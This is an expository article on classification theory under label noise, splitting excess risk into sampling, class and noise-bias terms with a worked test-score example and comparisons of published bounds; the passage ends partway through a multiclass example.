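# Excess risk under label noise: estimation error and approximation error

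## Risk, the Bayes classifier and noisy labels

Classification is the task of assigning an object to one of several fixed categories based on its measurable properties. A learning algorithm takes a training set of objects labelled with their categories and returns a rule, called a classifier, for classifying other objects. In practice some of the labels are wrong, for example because a clerk miscodes a record, a disease is hard to diagnose even for an expert, or a company buys cheap labels from crowd workers. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) list these causes among others in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, and trace study of the problem to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch on linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two classes apart.

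Such errors are called label noise. The classifier should still predict the correct label, even though some of its training labels are wrong. Its excess risk is its error rate, measured against the correct labels, minus that of the best possible classifier. Part of this excess, the estimation error, comes from having finitely many noisy examples and a limited set of candidate classifiers. The rest, the approximation error, comes from the noise itself, and more data does not remove it.

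### Risk and the best possible classifier

Write X for the features of an object, usually a list of numbers, and Y for its true label. The pairs (X, Y) are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. Most of what follows concerns two classes, 0 and 1. A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to every feature value x. The 0-1 loss is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the risk of f is the average of this loss, which is just the probability of a mistake:

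R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

The best prediction at x depends only on the posterior, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which need not be 0 or 1. For example, two patients may have identical test results, both correctly recorded, and only one may have the disease. This randomness is distinct from label noise because it would remain even if every label were correct. Some of the theory leaves it out. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, mostly assumes that a deterministic function fixes the true label of every x, in which case a perfect classifier exists.

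Now fix a point x. A classifier that predicts 1 there errs with probability 1 − η(x), and one that predicts 0 errs with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier f* takes the smaller of these at every point, so it predicts 1 when η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its risk, the Bayes risk, is the average of the smaller probability,

R(f*) = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))],

which never exceeds 1/2. With more than two classes f* picks the class with the largest posterior.

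The same pointwise comparison gives the excess risk of any other classifier f. Where f and f* agree, they err equally often. Where they disagree, one of them errs with probability η(x) and the other with probability 1 − η(x), and f has the larger of the two. The gap between those numbers is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over x gives

R(f) − R(f*) = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| dP(x), over the points where f(x) ≠ f*(x).

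Blanchard (2025), in *Lecture notes*, proves the identity in this pointwise way, and Rigollet and Weed (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, reach it by algebra on the whole expectation. Disagreement with f* is therefore expensive where the label is nearly certain and cheap where it is close to a coin toss. At a point with η(x) = 0.95 the wrong choice adds 0.9 to the error probability, whereas at η(x) = 0.55 it adds only 0.1. At η(x) = 1/2 it adds nothing, so it does not matter how f* breaks ties. It also follows that a classifier can be optimal while having a poor idea of η, provided it puts η on the correct side of 1/2 everywhere. (For several classes, the weight |2η(x) − 1| becomes the largest posterior at x minus the posterior of the class that f chose.)

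We will use the following example again with noisy labels. Let x be a single number, uniform on [0,1], and let η(x) = x. For instance, x could be a well-calibrated test score for some condition, so that three in ten people who score 0.3 have the condition. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when x ≥ 0.5. Its risk is the area under min(x, 1 − x), a triangle with base 1 and height 1/2, so even the best classifier is wrong a quarter of the time (R(f*) = 0.25).

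Consider next the classifier f_t that predicts 1 when x ≥ t, for some cutoff t between 0 and 1. It disagrees with f* only between t and 1/2, and integrating |2x − 1| over that stretch gives

R(f_t) − R(f*) = (t − 1/2)².

A classifier with a cutoff at 0.6 disagrees with f* on a tenth of all objects but makes only one more error per hundred objects, because f* itself does little better than chance on objects between 0.5 and 0.6.

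### Empirical risk minimisation and the textbook split

R(f) depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner cannot compute it from data and uses the empirical risk instead, which is the share of the n training examples that f gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a classifier f̂ with the lowest empirical risk in some class F.

The restriction to a class is necessary. In Blanchard's example without this restriction, x is uniform on [0,1] and the labels are fair coin tosses. The training points are all distinct, so some function reproduces every training label and has zero empirical risk. Its true risk is 1/2, the same as every other function's in this problem.

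Let f_F be the classifier in F with the lowest true risk. Adding and subtracting R(f_F) splits the excess risk:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)].

The term R(f̂) − R(f_F) is the excess risk due to the finite sample, which may lead ERM to choose something other than the best classifier in the class. The term R(f_F) − R(f*) is the excess risk due to the class, which may not contain f* or anything close to it. These are usually called estimation error and approximation error, for instance in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses "approximation error" for R(f_F) itself, without subtracting the Bayes risk, so in the test-score example it could never fall below 0.25. Neither meaning of "approximation error" involves wrong labels. The names "sampling error" for R(f̂) − R(f_F) and "class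 error" for R(f_F) − R(f*) are less ambiguous, and they leave "approximation error" available for the effect of the noise.

Enlarging F cannot increase the class error, since the best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one it contains. The effect on the sampling error takes slightly more work. Suppose that for every classifier in F the empirical risk lies within ε of the true risk. Then R(f̂) is at most the empirical risk of f̂ plus ε. The empirical risk of f̂ is no larger than that of f_F, because ERM minimised it, and the empirical risk of f_F is at most R(f_F) + ε. So

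R(f̂) ≤ R(f_F) + 2ε.

The smallest ε the sample allows grows with the number of classifiers in F, because a larger class has more chances to include one that looks good by accident. Rigollet and Weed show that for a class of M classifiers, one can take ε = √(log(2M/δ) / 2n) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guarantee 2ε is about 0.11 for ten classifiers and about 0.19 for a million.

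For infinite classes, the standard measure of size is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The cutoff rules f_t have VC dimension 1, because they can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals, which predict 1 between two movable endpoints, have VC dimension 2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that for a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best classifier in the class grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Equivalently, the bound on the sampling error with n examples grows like √(d/n) as d increases.

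The test-score example shows the trade-off between class error and sampling error. If the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the class error is 0.25 and the sampling error is zero, because both classifiers have risk 0.5. The class of cutoff rules includes both constants and f*, so its class error is zero. An ERM cutoff t̂ has a sampling error of (t̂ − 1/2)², which shrinks as the sample grows. If F contains every classifier, the class error is still zero, but ERM may return the function that repeats the training labels at the training points and predicts 0 everywhere else. That function has risk 0.5, so its sampling error is 0.25 however large n is.

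These statements concern guarantees and worst cases, so they do not necessarily apply to every learner. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that deep networks often have more parameters than is optimal under the trade-off, and that the theory suggests learning should be impossible for some architectures used in practice.

### Three models of label noise

Suppose now that the training set holds, in place of each true label Y, a recorded label Ỹ that may differ from it. The features are as before. In the general model of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, a transition matrix E(x) describes how the errors arise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an object with features x and true label i carries the recorded label j:

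E(x)_ij = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x).

Each row of E(x) sums to 1, and without noise E(x) is the identity matrix. Noise models differ mainly in what this matrix may depend on.

Under symmetric noise, the probability ρ of a wrong label is the same for all objects and all classes, and every wrong label is equally likely, so ρ alone describes the noise. Angluin and Laird introduced this model in 1988. Diochnos calls it random classification noise and writes η for the noise rate, which may confuse readers used to η as the posterior.

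Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a label error depends on the true label but not on x, so E is a constant matrix. With two classes, ρ₁ and ρ₀ determine E, where ρ₁ is the probability that a true 1 is labeled 0 and ρ₀ is the probability that a true 0 is labeled 1. This model suits cases where one kind of mistake is more likely than the other, such as when annotators miss a condition more often than they report one that is absent.

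Under instance-dependent noise, the error probabilities ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) depend on x as well as on the true label. This is the most general of the three models and the most realistic, since experts find some cases harder than others. A well-studied special case is Massart noise, in which the flip probability can vary with x but never exceeds a constant smaller than 1/2.

All of these assume that errors on different examples are independent. Diochnos also treats malicious classification noise, in which an adversary gets random chances to corrupt a label and can base each decision on the earlier examples. The examples are then no longer independent, and no matrix E(x) describes the noise.

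Given the matrix, the posterior of the recorded label follows from the law of total probability. An object at x can carry the recorded label j by having any true label i and then turning from i into j, so P(Ỹ = j | X = x) is the sum over i of E(x)_ij times the posterior of i. Collecting the posteriors of all classes in a vector η(x), one gets

η̃(x) = E(x)ᵀη(x),

where the transpose appears because the sum runs down the columns. For two classes, with η and η̃ again denoting the probability of label 1, Cannings and colleagues write this as

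η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) η(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − η(x)).

The recorded 1s are the true 1s that survived plus the true 0s that flipped.

### The running example with noise

Return to the test scores, with x uniform on [0,1] and η(x) = x, and add class-conditional noise. True 1s flip with probability 0.4 and true 0s with probability 0.1. Then

η̃(x) = 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x.

A quarter of all recorded labels are wrong, which matches the Bayes risk of 0.25 only by coincidence. The clean posterior crosses 1/2 at x = 0.5. The noisy posterior starts at 0.1, rises half as fast, and crosses 1/2 at x = 0.8. At every score between 0.5 and 0.8, most people have the condition, but most are recorded as not having it.

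The noisy risk of a classifier is its probability of disagreeing with the recorded label, R̃(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Ỹ). Diochnos calls it the disagreement rate, and Cannings and colleagues the corrupted risk. The classifier that minimises it is the noisy Bayes classifier f̃*, which predicts 1 when η̃(x) ≥ 1/2. Everything derived above for clean labels carries over with η̃ in place of η, including the excess-risk formula. For the cutoff rules the noisy risk works out as

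R̃(f_t) = 0.5t² − 0.8t + 0.65.

The noisy risk is lowest at the cutoff t = 0.8, where it equals 0.33. The true Bayes classifier has its cutoff at 0.5 and a noisy risk of 0.375, so it looks worse on the recorded labels.

A learner cannot detect this mistake from the sample alone. A second population with correct labels and a true posterior of 0.1 + 0.5x would produce data with exactly the same distribution as the noisy data here, and in that population 0.8 is the right cutoff. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge of the flip rates or of some correct labels.

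Noise-ignorant ERM, as Zhu and colleagues call it, minimises the empirical risk on recorded labels as though they were true. When it chooses among the cutoff rules, its cutoff settles near 0.8 as the sample grows. The approximation error is zero because the class contains f*, but the estimation error, R(f̂) − R(f_F), does not shrink towards zero as it would on clean data. The textbook split therefore needs a different form when labels are noisy.

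## How the excess risk splits when labels are noisy

As the noisy sample grows, noise-ignorant ERM settles on the classifier in F with the lowest noisy risk. Call this classifier g. It need not be f_F, the classifier in F with the lowest clean risk, so a split for noisy labels has to pass through g. Inserting g and the noisy Bayes classifier f̃* between f̂ and f* gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f̃*)] + [R(f̃*) − R(f*)].

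The equation holds exactly for any noise because the R(g) and R(f̃*) terms cancel. All the risks in it are clean risks, even though g and f̃* are the best classifiers for noisy risk.

The sampling error, R(f̂) − R(g), arises because the learner has only finitely many noisy examples. The class error, R(g) − R(f̃*), arises because F may not contain f̃*. Their sum is the estimation error, R(f̂) − R(f̃*). The noise bias, or approximation error, is R(f̃*) − R(f*), the excess risk of the best possible predictor of the recorded labels. The estimation error depends on the sample and the choice of F, whereas the noise bias depends only on the population and its label noise, so it is the same for a straight-line rule and a deep network. With correct labels, f̃* equals f* and g equals f_F, so the noise bias is zero and the textbook split into sampling error and class error remains.

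By the excess-risk formula for clean labels, the noise bias is the integral of |2η(x) − 1| over the points where f̃* and f* disagree. In the test-score example, they disagree on scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so the noise bias is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. A learner with unlimited noisy records would therefore end with a clean risk of 0.34 instead of 0.25.

Ties need more care than they did with clean labels because the noise bias can depend on how f̃* breaks them. When η̃(x) = 1/2, both predictions have the same noisy risk, but η(x) may be far from 1/2. Here, f̃* predicts 1 at ties by convention.

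### Why the estimation error can be negative

No classifier has a lower clean risk than f*, so the noise bias is never negative. The sampling error and the class error can be negative. Each is a difference in clean risk between two classifiers chosen for low noisy risk, and a classifier with a higher noisy risk can have a lower clean risk.

The class of all cutoff rules in the running example contains f̃*, so g is the rule with cutoff 0.8 and the class error is zero. If the sample gives a learned cutoff of 0.7, the excess risk is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The noise bias is still 0.09, so the estimation error is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. It is negative because the learned cutoff is closer than g's cutoff to the true optimum, 0.5.

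| Learned cutoff | Clean excess risk | Noise bias | Estimation error | Noisy excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Such luck does not help on average if the learned cutoff is distributed symmetrically around 0.8. For example, if the cutoff is 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, the estimation errors are −0.05 and 0.07. Their mean is 0.01, which is the variance of the cutoff.

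The class error can be negative too, and the gain is then systematic. Suppose the users of the test rule out any cutoff above 0.5. The noisy risk of a cutoff rule falls from t = 0 to t = 0.8, so the best permitted rule on noisy labels is the one with its cutoff at 0.5, which is f*. The noise bias is still 0.09, but the class error of −0.09 cancels it, so the excess risk of g is zero.

The sign of the estimation error depends on where a classifier departs from f̃*. With two classes, a classifier f that differs from f̃* at a point where f̃* and f* agree must be wrong about the more likely true label there. If f differs from f̃* at a point where f̃* and f* disagree, then f agrees with f*, and its clean risk improves. So

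R(f) − R(f̃*) = (loss where f* and f̃* agree) − (gain where f* and f̃* disagree),

and both the loss and the gain are integrals of |2η(x) − 1| over the points in question at which f differs from f̃*. A cutoff of 0.7 differs from f̃* only on scores between 0.7 and 0.8, where the two Bayes classifiers disagree, and the gain is 0.05. A cutoff of 0.9 differs from it only between 0.8 and 0.9, where they agree, and the loss is 0.07.

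### Bounding the estimation error through the noisy risk

A learner with only noisy labels cannot tell the points of gain from the points of loss, since that would require knowing f*. Nor can it estimate R(f̂) − R(g) from held-out data, because the held-out labels are noisy as well. Measured in noisy risk, the same two steps behave much better:

R̃(f̂) − R̃(f̃*) = [R̃(f̂) − R̃(g)] + [R̃(g) − R̃(f̃*)].

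Both brackets are nonnegative, because g has the lowest noisy risk in F and f̃* has the lowest noisy risk of all classifiers. The earlier argument for ERM also applies here, so if the empirical risk of every classifier in F on the noisy sample is within ε of its noisy risk, then R̃(f̂) ≤ R̃(g) + 2ε.

Bounds on the clean excess risk therefore usually control the noisy excess risk first and then convert it into clean risk. Cannings and colleagues prove such a bound without requiring f* and f̃* to agree. For every classifier f, their bound is the noise bias plus the smaller of two quantities. One is the probability that f differs from f̃* at a point where f̃* and f* agree. The other is a multiple of the noisy excess risk, plus a correction for points where the recorded labels are much closer to a 50/50 split than the true ones. Their proof replaces the gain, which enters with a minus sign, with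 zero.

The bound therefore cannot fall below the noise bias. For a cutoff of 0.7, the bound is 0.09 and the true excess risk is 0.04. For a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is about 0.19 and the true excess risk is 0.16. This looseness matters less with more data. If the noisy excess risk of a sequence of classifiers goes to zero, the bound goes to the noise bias, provided that exact ties in the noisy posterior have probability zero.

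The table above also shows why the conversion is needed. Cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same noisy excess risk, 0.005, but their estimation errors are −0.05 and 0.07. A small noisy excess risk means that f̂ predicts recorded labels nearly as well as f̃* does. Many cutoffs near 0.8 do so because the two recorded labels are almost equally likely there.

### Measuring the noise bias within the class

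Another split of the same excess risk passes through f_F instead of f̃*:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)].

The sampling error is the same as before and can still be negative. The difference R(g) − R(f_F) is the noise bias within the class, and R(f_F) − R(f*) is the textbook class error. Neither difference can be negative, because f_F has the lowest clean risk in F and f* has the lowest clean risk overall.

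Both splits divide the same remainder, R(g) − R(f*), which is the excess risk left when the noisy sample is unlimited. They coincide when F contains both f* and f̃*, as the class of all cutoff rules does, but can differ otherwise. If F excludes cutoffs above 0.5, the split through f̃* has a noise bias of 0.09 and a class error of −0.09, while both terms of the split through f_F are zero. Conversely, noise that leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged can still change which member of a class is best, if the class does not contain the Bayes classifier.

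The difference R(f̃*) − R(f*) is the excess risk that label noise leaves, in the large-sample limit, for a learner whose class is rich enough to reproduce f̃*. For someone committed to F who has plenty of data, R(g) − R(f_F) is how much correcting every label would reduce the risk. This reduction is zero for the users who rule out high cutoffs, so they have no reason to pay for better labels once their sample is large.

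Research on noise-tolerant learning mostly concerns the noise bias within the class. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) calls a learning method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels and training on noise-free labels lead to the same accuracy on noise-free data. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) applies this definition to the functions g and f_F that minimise the noisy and the clean risk, respectively, over a chosen family. For the 0-1 loss, the condition is R(g) = R(f_F), so the two functions may differ as long as their clean accuracies match. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) also takes both minimisers from one class.

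Ghosh and colleagues report that the 0-1 loss is tolerant to symmetric noise at any rate below 50%, and to noise that varies with x if the best classifier makes no errors on clean data. The running example meets neither condition because its flip rates differ between the classes and its Bayes risk is 0.25.

The symmetric case takes one line. A classifier disagrees with the recorded label if it errs and the label survived, or if it is right and the label flipped, so

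R̃(f) = (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ(1 − R(f)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f).

For ρ < 1/2, the noisy risk is an increasing function of the clean risk, so ordering classifiers by either risk gives the same ranking. Diochnos calls this preserving the ordering of hypotheses and uses it to justify ERM under such noise. The best classifier in any class is then the same for both risks, and the noise bias is zero in both splits.

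### Two meanings of "approximation error"

The textbook approximation error, R(f_F) − R(f*), concerns how well a class of functions can approximate the best classifier. In work on label noise the phrase can also refer to how well the noisy distribution approximates the clean one. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, use it in this way. They assume that the two flip probabilities at any x sum to at most ρ. They then bound the excess risk of noise-ignorant ERM over the best clean risk in F by

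3Cρ + 4G(n),

with high probability. Here C is the most that changing a label can change the loss, which is 1 for the 0-1 loss, and G(n) is a limit on the gap between empirical and true risk anywhere in F, like ε above. They call 4G(n) an estimation error and 3Cρ an irreducible error, "conceptually similar to the approximation error", because it comes from approximating the clean distribution with noisy samples.

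The bound compares the risk with that of f_F, so it does not include the textbook approximation error. The term 3Cρ does not come from the class F, and enlarging F does not reduce it.

The constant 3C comes from a worst-case argument. Im and Grigas show that the clean risk of any function in F exceeds its noisy risk by at most 3Cρ/2. A gap of this size counts twice, once for the classifier ERM chose and once for the one it should have chosen. In the running example ρ is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the bound on the irreducible part is 1.5, while the true value is 0.09. Excess risk under the 0-1 loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ρ is below 1/3.

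Im and Grigas prove that for every method that learns from noisy labels alone, there is a population and a noise pattern for which the expected excess risk over f* is at least ρ/16, however large the sample. They construct two populations that share a feature value b at which recorded labels are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For ρ = 0.5, the true posterior at b is 2/3 in one population, where a quarter of the true 1s flip, and 1/3 in the other, where a quarter of the true 0s flip. The recorded data have the same distribution in both, so a learner can only guess which label is better at b. Their upper and lower bounds are both proportional to ρ, but for the 0-1 loss the constants are 3 and 1/16, a factor of 48 apart.

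Zhu and colleagues call the part of the excess risk that noise makes unavoidable the irreducible error. They also report that a linear classifier on raw pixels is robust to noise but has a large approximation error, by which they mean the error caused by the limits of linear functions.

### Three published splits

Papers with similar titles also bound different quantities. Zhu and colleagues analyse noise-ignorant ERM under instance-dependent noise. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies deep networks. *Learning with Noisy Ground Truth* (Lu and He, 2024) surveys methods for image classification and 3D scene reconstruction, sorting them using a split of the risk.

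| Work | Risk | Comparator | Where the noise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Clean risk of f̂ | f*, the clean Bayes classifier | In a separate irreducible term, and in a factor that scales up the estimation term |
| Liu and colleagues | Noisy risk of f̂ | The function with the lowest clean risk | In no separate term; only in the risk itself |
| Lu and He | Clean risk of f̂, averaged over samples | The function with the lowest clean risk | In a "fitting error", the cost of training on the wrong labels as well as the right ones |

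The split by Zhu and colleagues is the closest to the one through f̃*. They assume that F contains f̃*, which makes the class error zero, and their bound is an irreducible term plus a scaled estimation term. The irreducible term is a probability rather than a difference of risks. It is at least the probability that f* and f̃* disagree, with no weighting by |2η(x) − 1|, so in the running example it is at least 0.3, while the noise bias is 0.09.

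Liu and colleagues split their bound into a statistical error and an approximation error. The statistical error is the largest gap between empirical and expected noisy risk over a class of networks. The approximation error is the smallest distance between the outputs of a network in the class and those of the true classifier, so it has its textbook meaning and reflects only the class. Their theorem for noisy training data bounds the noisy risk of f̂ minus the noisy risk of the clean optimum f*. This difference can be negative even when f̂ is worse than f* on correct labels. The running example illustrates this with the 0-1 loss, which lies outside their assumptions. A cutoff of 0.7 has noisy risk 0.335 and f* has noisy risk 0.375, so the difference is −0.04, while the clean excess risk is +0.04. A bound on this difference therefore does not by itself limit the clean excess risk. Their theorem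 also bounds a clean excess risk, but for a network trained on clean labels.

Lu and He use an exact identity, as the two splits above do, but they pass through a classifier that no learner can compute. This is the one in F with the lowest empirical risk on the correctly labelled part of the training set, which we write f_c. Their three terms are

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_c) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_c)],

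averaged over training samples. They call these the approximation error, the estimation error and the fitting error. The approximation error is again the textbook one. The estimation error depends on how many correctly labelled examples there are, and the fitting error is the only term that can be negative. They use the split to classify remedies. Extra or augmented data reduce the estimation error. Robust losses, early stopping and the selection of examples that are probably clean reduce the fitting error, and methods that repair labels reduce both.

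This separation is clean only if the correctly labelled examples are a fair sample of the population. They are if every label is equally likely to be wrong, as in Lu and He's set-up for classification. In the running example they are not, because 90% of the true 0s keep their label but only 60% of the true 1s do. Among the correctly labelled examples at score x, the 1s outnumber the 0s only when 0.6x > 0.9(1 − x), that is, when x > 0.6. With unlimited data, f_c therefore has its cutoff at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its excess risk is 0.01, which Lu and He's split counts as estimation error even though more data would not remove it. The fitting error is the remaining 0.08. Even a filter that discarded only the wrongly labelled examples, and all of them, would leave a small bias, because it would discard more true 1s than true 0s.

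## When label noise changes the best classifier

The noise bias is the clean margin |2η(x) − 1| integrated over the points where f̃* and f* disagree. Noise can therefore distort the posterior a great deal without adding bias, as long as the most likely label at each point stays the same. It adds the most bias where it overturns a label that was nearly certain. The share of wrong labels does not appear in the formula and is a poor guide to the bias.

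### Equal flip rates in both classes

Suppose that at each x, true 0s and true 1s flip with the same probability ρ(x). The noisy posterior is then ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x), and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives

2η̃(x) − 1 = (1 − 2ρ(x))(2η(x) − 1).

If ρ(x) is below 1/2 for every x, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so η̃(x) lies on the same side of 1/2 as η(x). The two Bayes classifiers therefore agree everywhere and the noise bias is zero, even if the flip rate varies from one object to another.

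Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this and conclude that if the flip rate stays below some constant smaller than 1/2, any method whose noisy risk approaches the lowest possible noisy risk also has a clean risk that approaches the lowest possible clean risk. They rewrite the clean risk as a noisy risk in which each object has weight 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)), plus a term that is the same for all classifiers. Changing an object's weight does not change the best prediction for it. However, a learner restricted to a small class of classifiers may have to get some objects wrong to get others right, and the weights can then change which classifier in the class is best.

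The overall flip rate of each class is not enough to determine the noise bias. Suppose we take the test scores again and flip 45% of all labels at scores above 0.5 and none below. Most people with high scores have the condition, so most of the flipped labels are true 1s. Over the whole population, about 34% of the true 1s and 11% of the true 0s are mislabeled. These rates are close to the 40% and 10% of the running example, but the noise bias is zero instead of 0.09.

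To leave the best classifier unchanged, the flip rate must be below 1/2 at every point, not just on average. Suppose that 51% of the labels at scores above 0.9 flip and all other labels are correct. Only about 5% of the labels are wrong, but f̃* now predicts 0 for the people who are most likely to have the condition. The noise bias is the integral of 2x − 1 from 0.9 to 1, which is 0.09, the same as in the running example, where a quarter of the labels are wrong. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, report from theory and experiments that accuracy can fall at low noise levels if the noise depends on the features, and that the most harmful flips create a new class boundary far from the true one.

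Equal flip rates protect only the threshold 1/2. Menon and colleagues show that for any other threshold t, the rule η(x) > t corresponds to the noisy rule

η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t).

Suppose missing a positive is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the best rule predicts 1 whenever η(x) exceeds 0.2. With a flip rate of 0.3, the matching threshold on the noisy posterior is 0.38. The noisy posterior never falls below 0.3, so a learner that kept the threshold at 0.2 would predict 1 for every x. If the flip rate varies with x, so does the correct threshold, and finding it requires knowing ρ(x).

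### When zero noise bias is not enough

A zero noise bias helps only a learner that converges to f̃*. Cannings and colleagues show that, when the flip rates are equal, constant and below 1/2, two methods converge to f̃*. The first is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the k training examples closest to x. Here k must grow with the sample size, but more slowly. The second is the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, if the features are bounded.

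Linear discriminant analysis usually does not converge to f̃*. It treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, estimates the share and centre of each class from the labels, and computes a straight boundary from these estimates. Wrong labels distort the estimates, which can shift the boundary. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, 90% of the objects belong to class 0, the clouds have centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and 30% of the labels flip. The lowest possible error rate is 7.0%. The error of linear discriminant analysis stays above this even in large samples, and their formula gives a limit of about 8.6%. The boundary has the right direction but crosses the horizontal axis at about 2.0 instead of 1.1. If the classes are equally common, the distortions cancel. Otherwise, at any given noise rate, they cancel only for one distance between the centres. The split through f̃* counts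 the extra 1.6 percentage points as estimation error, although more data does not remove them.

Finite samples also limit accuracy. Menon and colleagues trained two methods to tell handwritten 6s from 7s, after discarding images so that a straight line could separate the rest. They flipped labels most often near that line, at the same rate for both digits, so the noise bias was zero. With 16% of the labels flipped, both methods were still almost 99% accurate on clean test labels. With 45% flipped, accuracy was 69% for ridge regression, a linear method, and 81% for the Isotron, which also learns how the posterior rises with the linear score.

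### Unequal flip rates

If the flip rates differ, the identity gains a second term:

2η̃(x) − 1 = (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))(2η(x) − 1) + ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x).

As before, ρ₁ is the probability that a true 1 flips and ρ₀ the probability that a true 0 flips, and we assume that they add up to less than 1. The added term lowers the noisy posterior if true 1s flip more often and raises it if true 0s do. For class-conditional noise both rates are constant, and solving η̃(x) ≥ 1/2 for η(x) shows that f̃* predicts 1 when

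η(x) ≥ (1/2 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, state this result, with ρ₊₁ and ρ₋₁ for the two rates. The noisy Bayes classifier therefore uses the same posterior as f* but cuts it in a different place. In the running example the cutoff is (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.8, as found earlier. The distance from 1/2 is

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / (2(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)),

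so a given difference between the rates does more damage when the total noise is high. With uniform scores, the noise bias is the square of this distance as long as the cutoff lies between 0 and 1.

| True 1s flipped | True 0s flipped | Wrong labels overall | Cutoff of f̃* | Noise bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 0.625 | 0.016 |
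| 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |

In the last row, f̃* predicts 0 for almost every object. This can happen when only confirmed cases are labeled 1 and all others are labeled 0, because many true 1s are then mislabeled but no true 0s are.

A more flexible method does not avoid the shift. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* notes that the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier is not consistent under class-conditional noise, meaning its excess risk does not go to zero as the sample grows. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the flip rates can move the cutoff back to 1/2 by weighting errors on recorded 0s and recorded 1s differently.

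Class-conditional noise preserves the ranking of objects, since η̃ increases with η. As a consequence, Menon and colleagues recall, such noise does not change which classifier minimises the balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. That classifier predicts 1 when the posterior exceeds the overall share of 1s. In the running example, 35% of the recorded labels are 1s, and the noisy posterior reaches 0.35 at a score of 0.5. Because the true classes are equally common there, a learner who minimised the balanced error on the noisy records would get f*. This no longer holds when the flip rate varies with x, even if the rate is the same for both classes.

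For flip rates that vary with both x and the true label, Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition for agreement. At a point where η(x) > 1/2, f̃* agrees with f* when

ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x) < (2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)).

Where η(x) < 1/2, the same condition holds with the classes exchanged. The right-hand side is small when η(x) is close to 1/2 or the total noise is close to 1, so the two flip rates must be nearly equal there. Where η(x) = 1, the condition reduces to ρ₁(x) < 1/2. In the running example, the condition fails only at scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The same flip rates would not change the best classifier in a population with no scores in that range.

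The two flip rates can differ at almost every point and still satisfy the condition. For example, an annotator might ignore the true label in 40% of cases and write 1 with probability x instead. Then ρ₀(x) = 0.4x and ρ₁(x) = 0.4(1 − x), and about 13% of the labels are wrong. But the flips in the two directions cancel at every score, so η̃(x) = x and the recorded labels have the same distribution as the true ones. Cannings and colleagues study a wider family of this kind, in which the chance of mislabelling an object depends on how much it looks like a member of the other class. Their example is a doctor who is more likely to call a malignant tumour benign the more benign it appears.

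### More than two classes

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the clean and noisy posteriors have the same most likely class at every x, including any ties. The noise bias is then zero. With two classes, immunity fails only near the boundary or under heavy noise. With three or more, moderate noise between two of the classes can break it.

Take an object with clean posterior η = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and suppose that 30% of the true 1s carry the label 2 while all other labels are correct. Class 1 loses 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 to class 2, so

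η̃ = (0.28, 0.47, 0.25).

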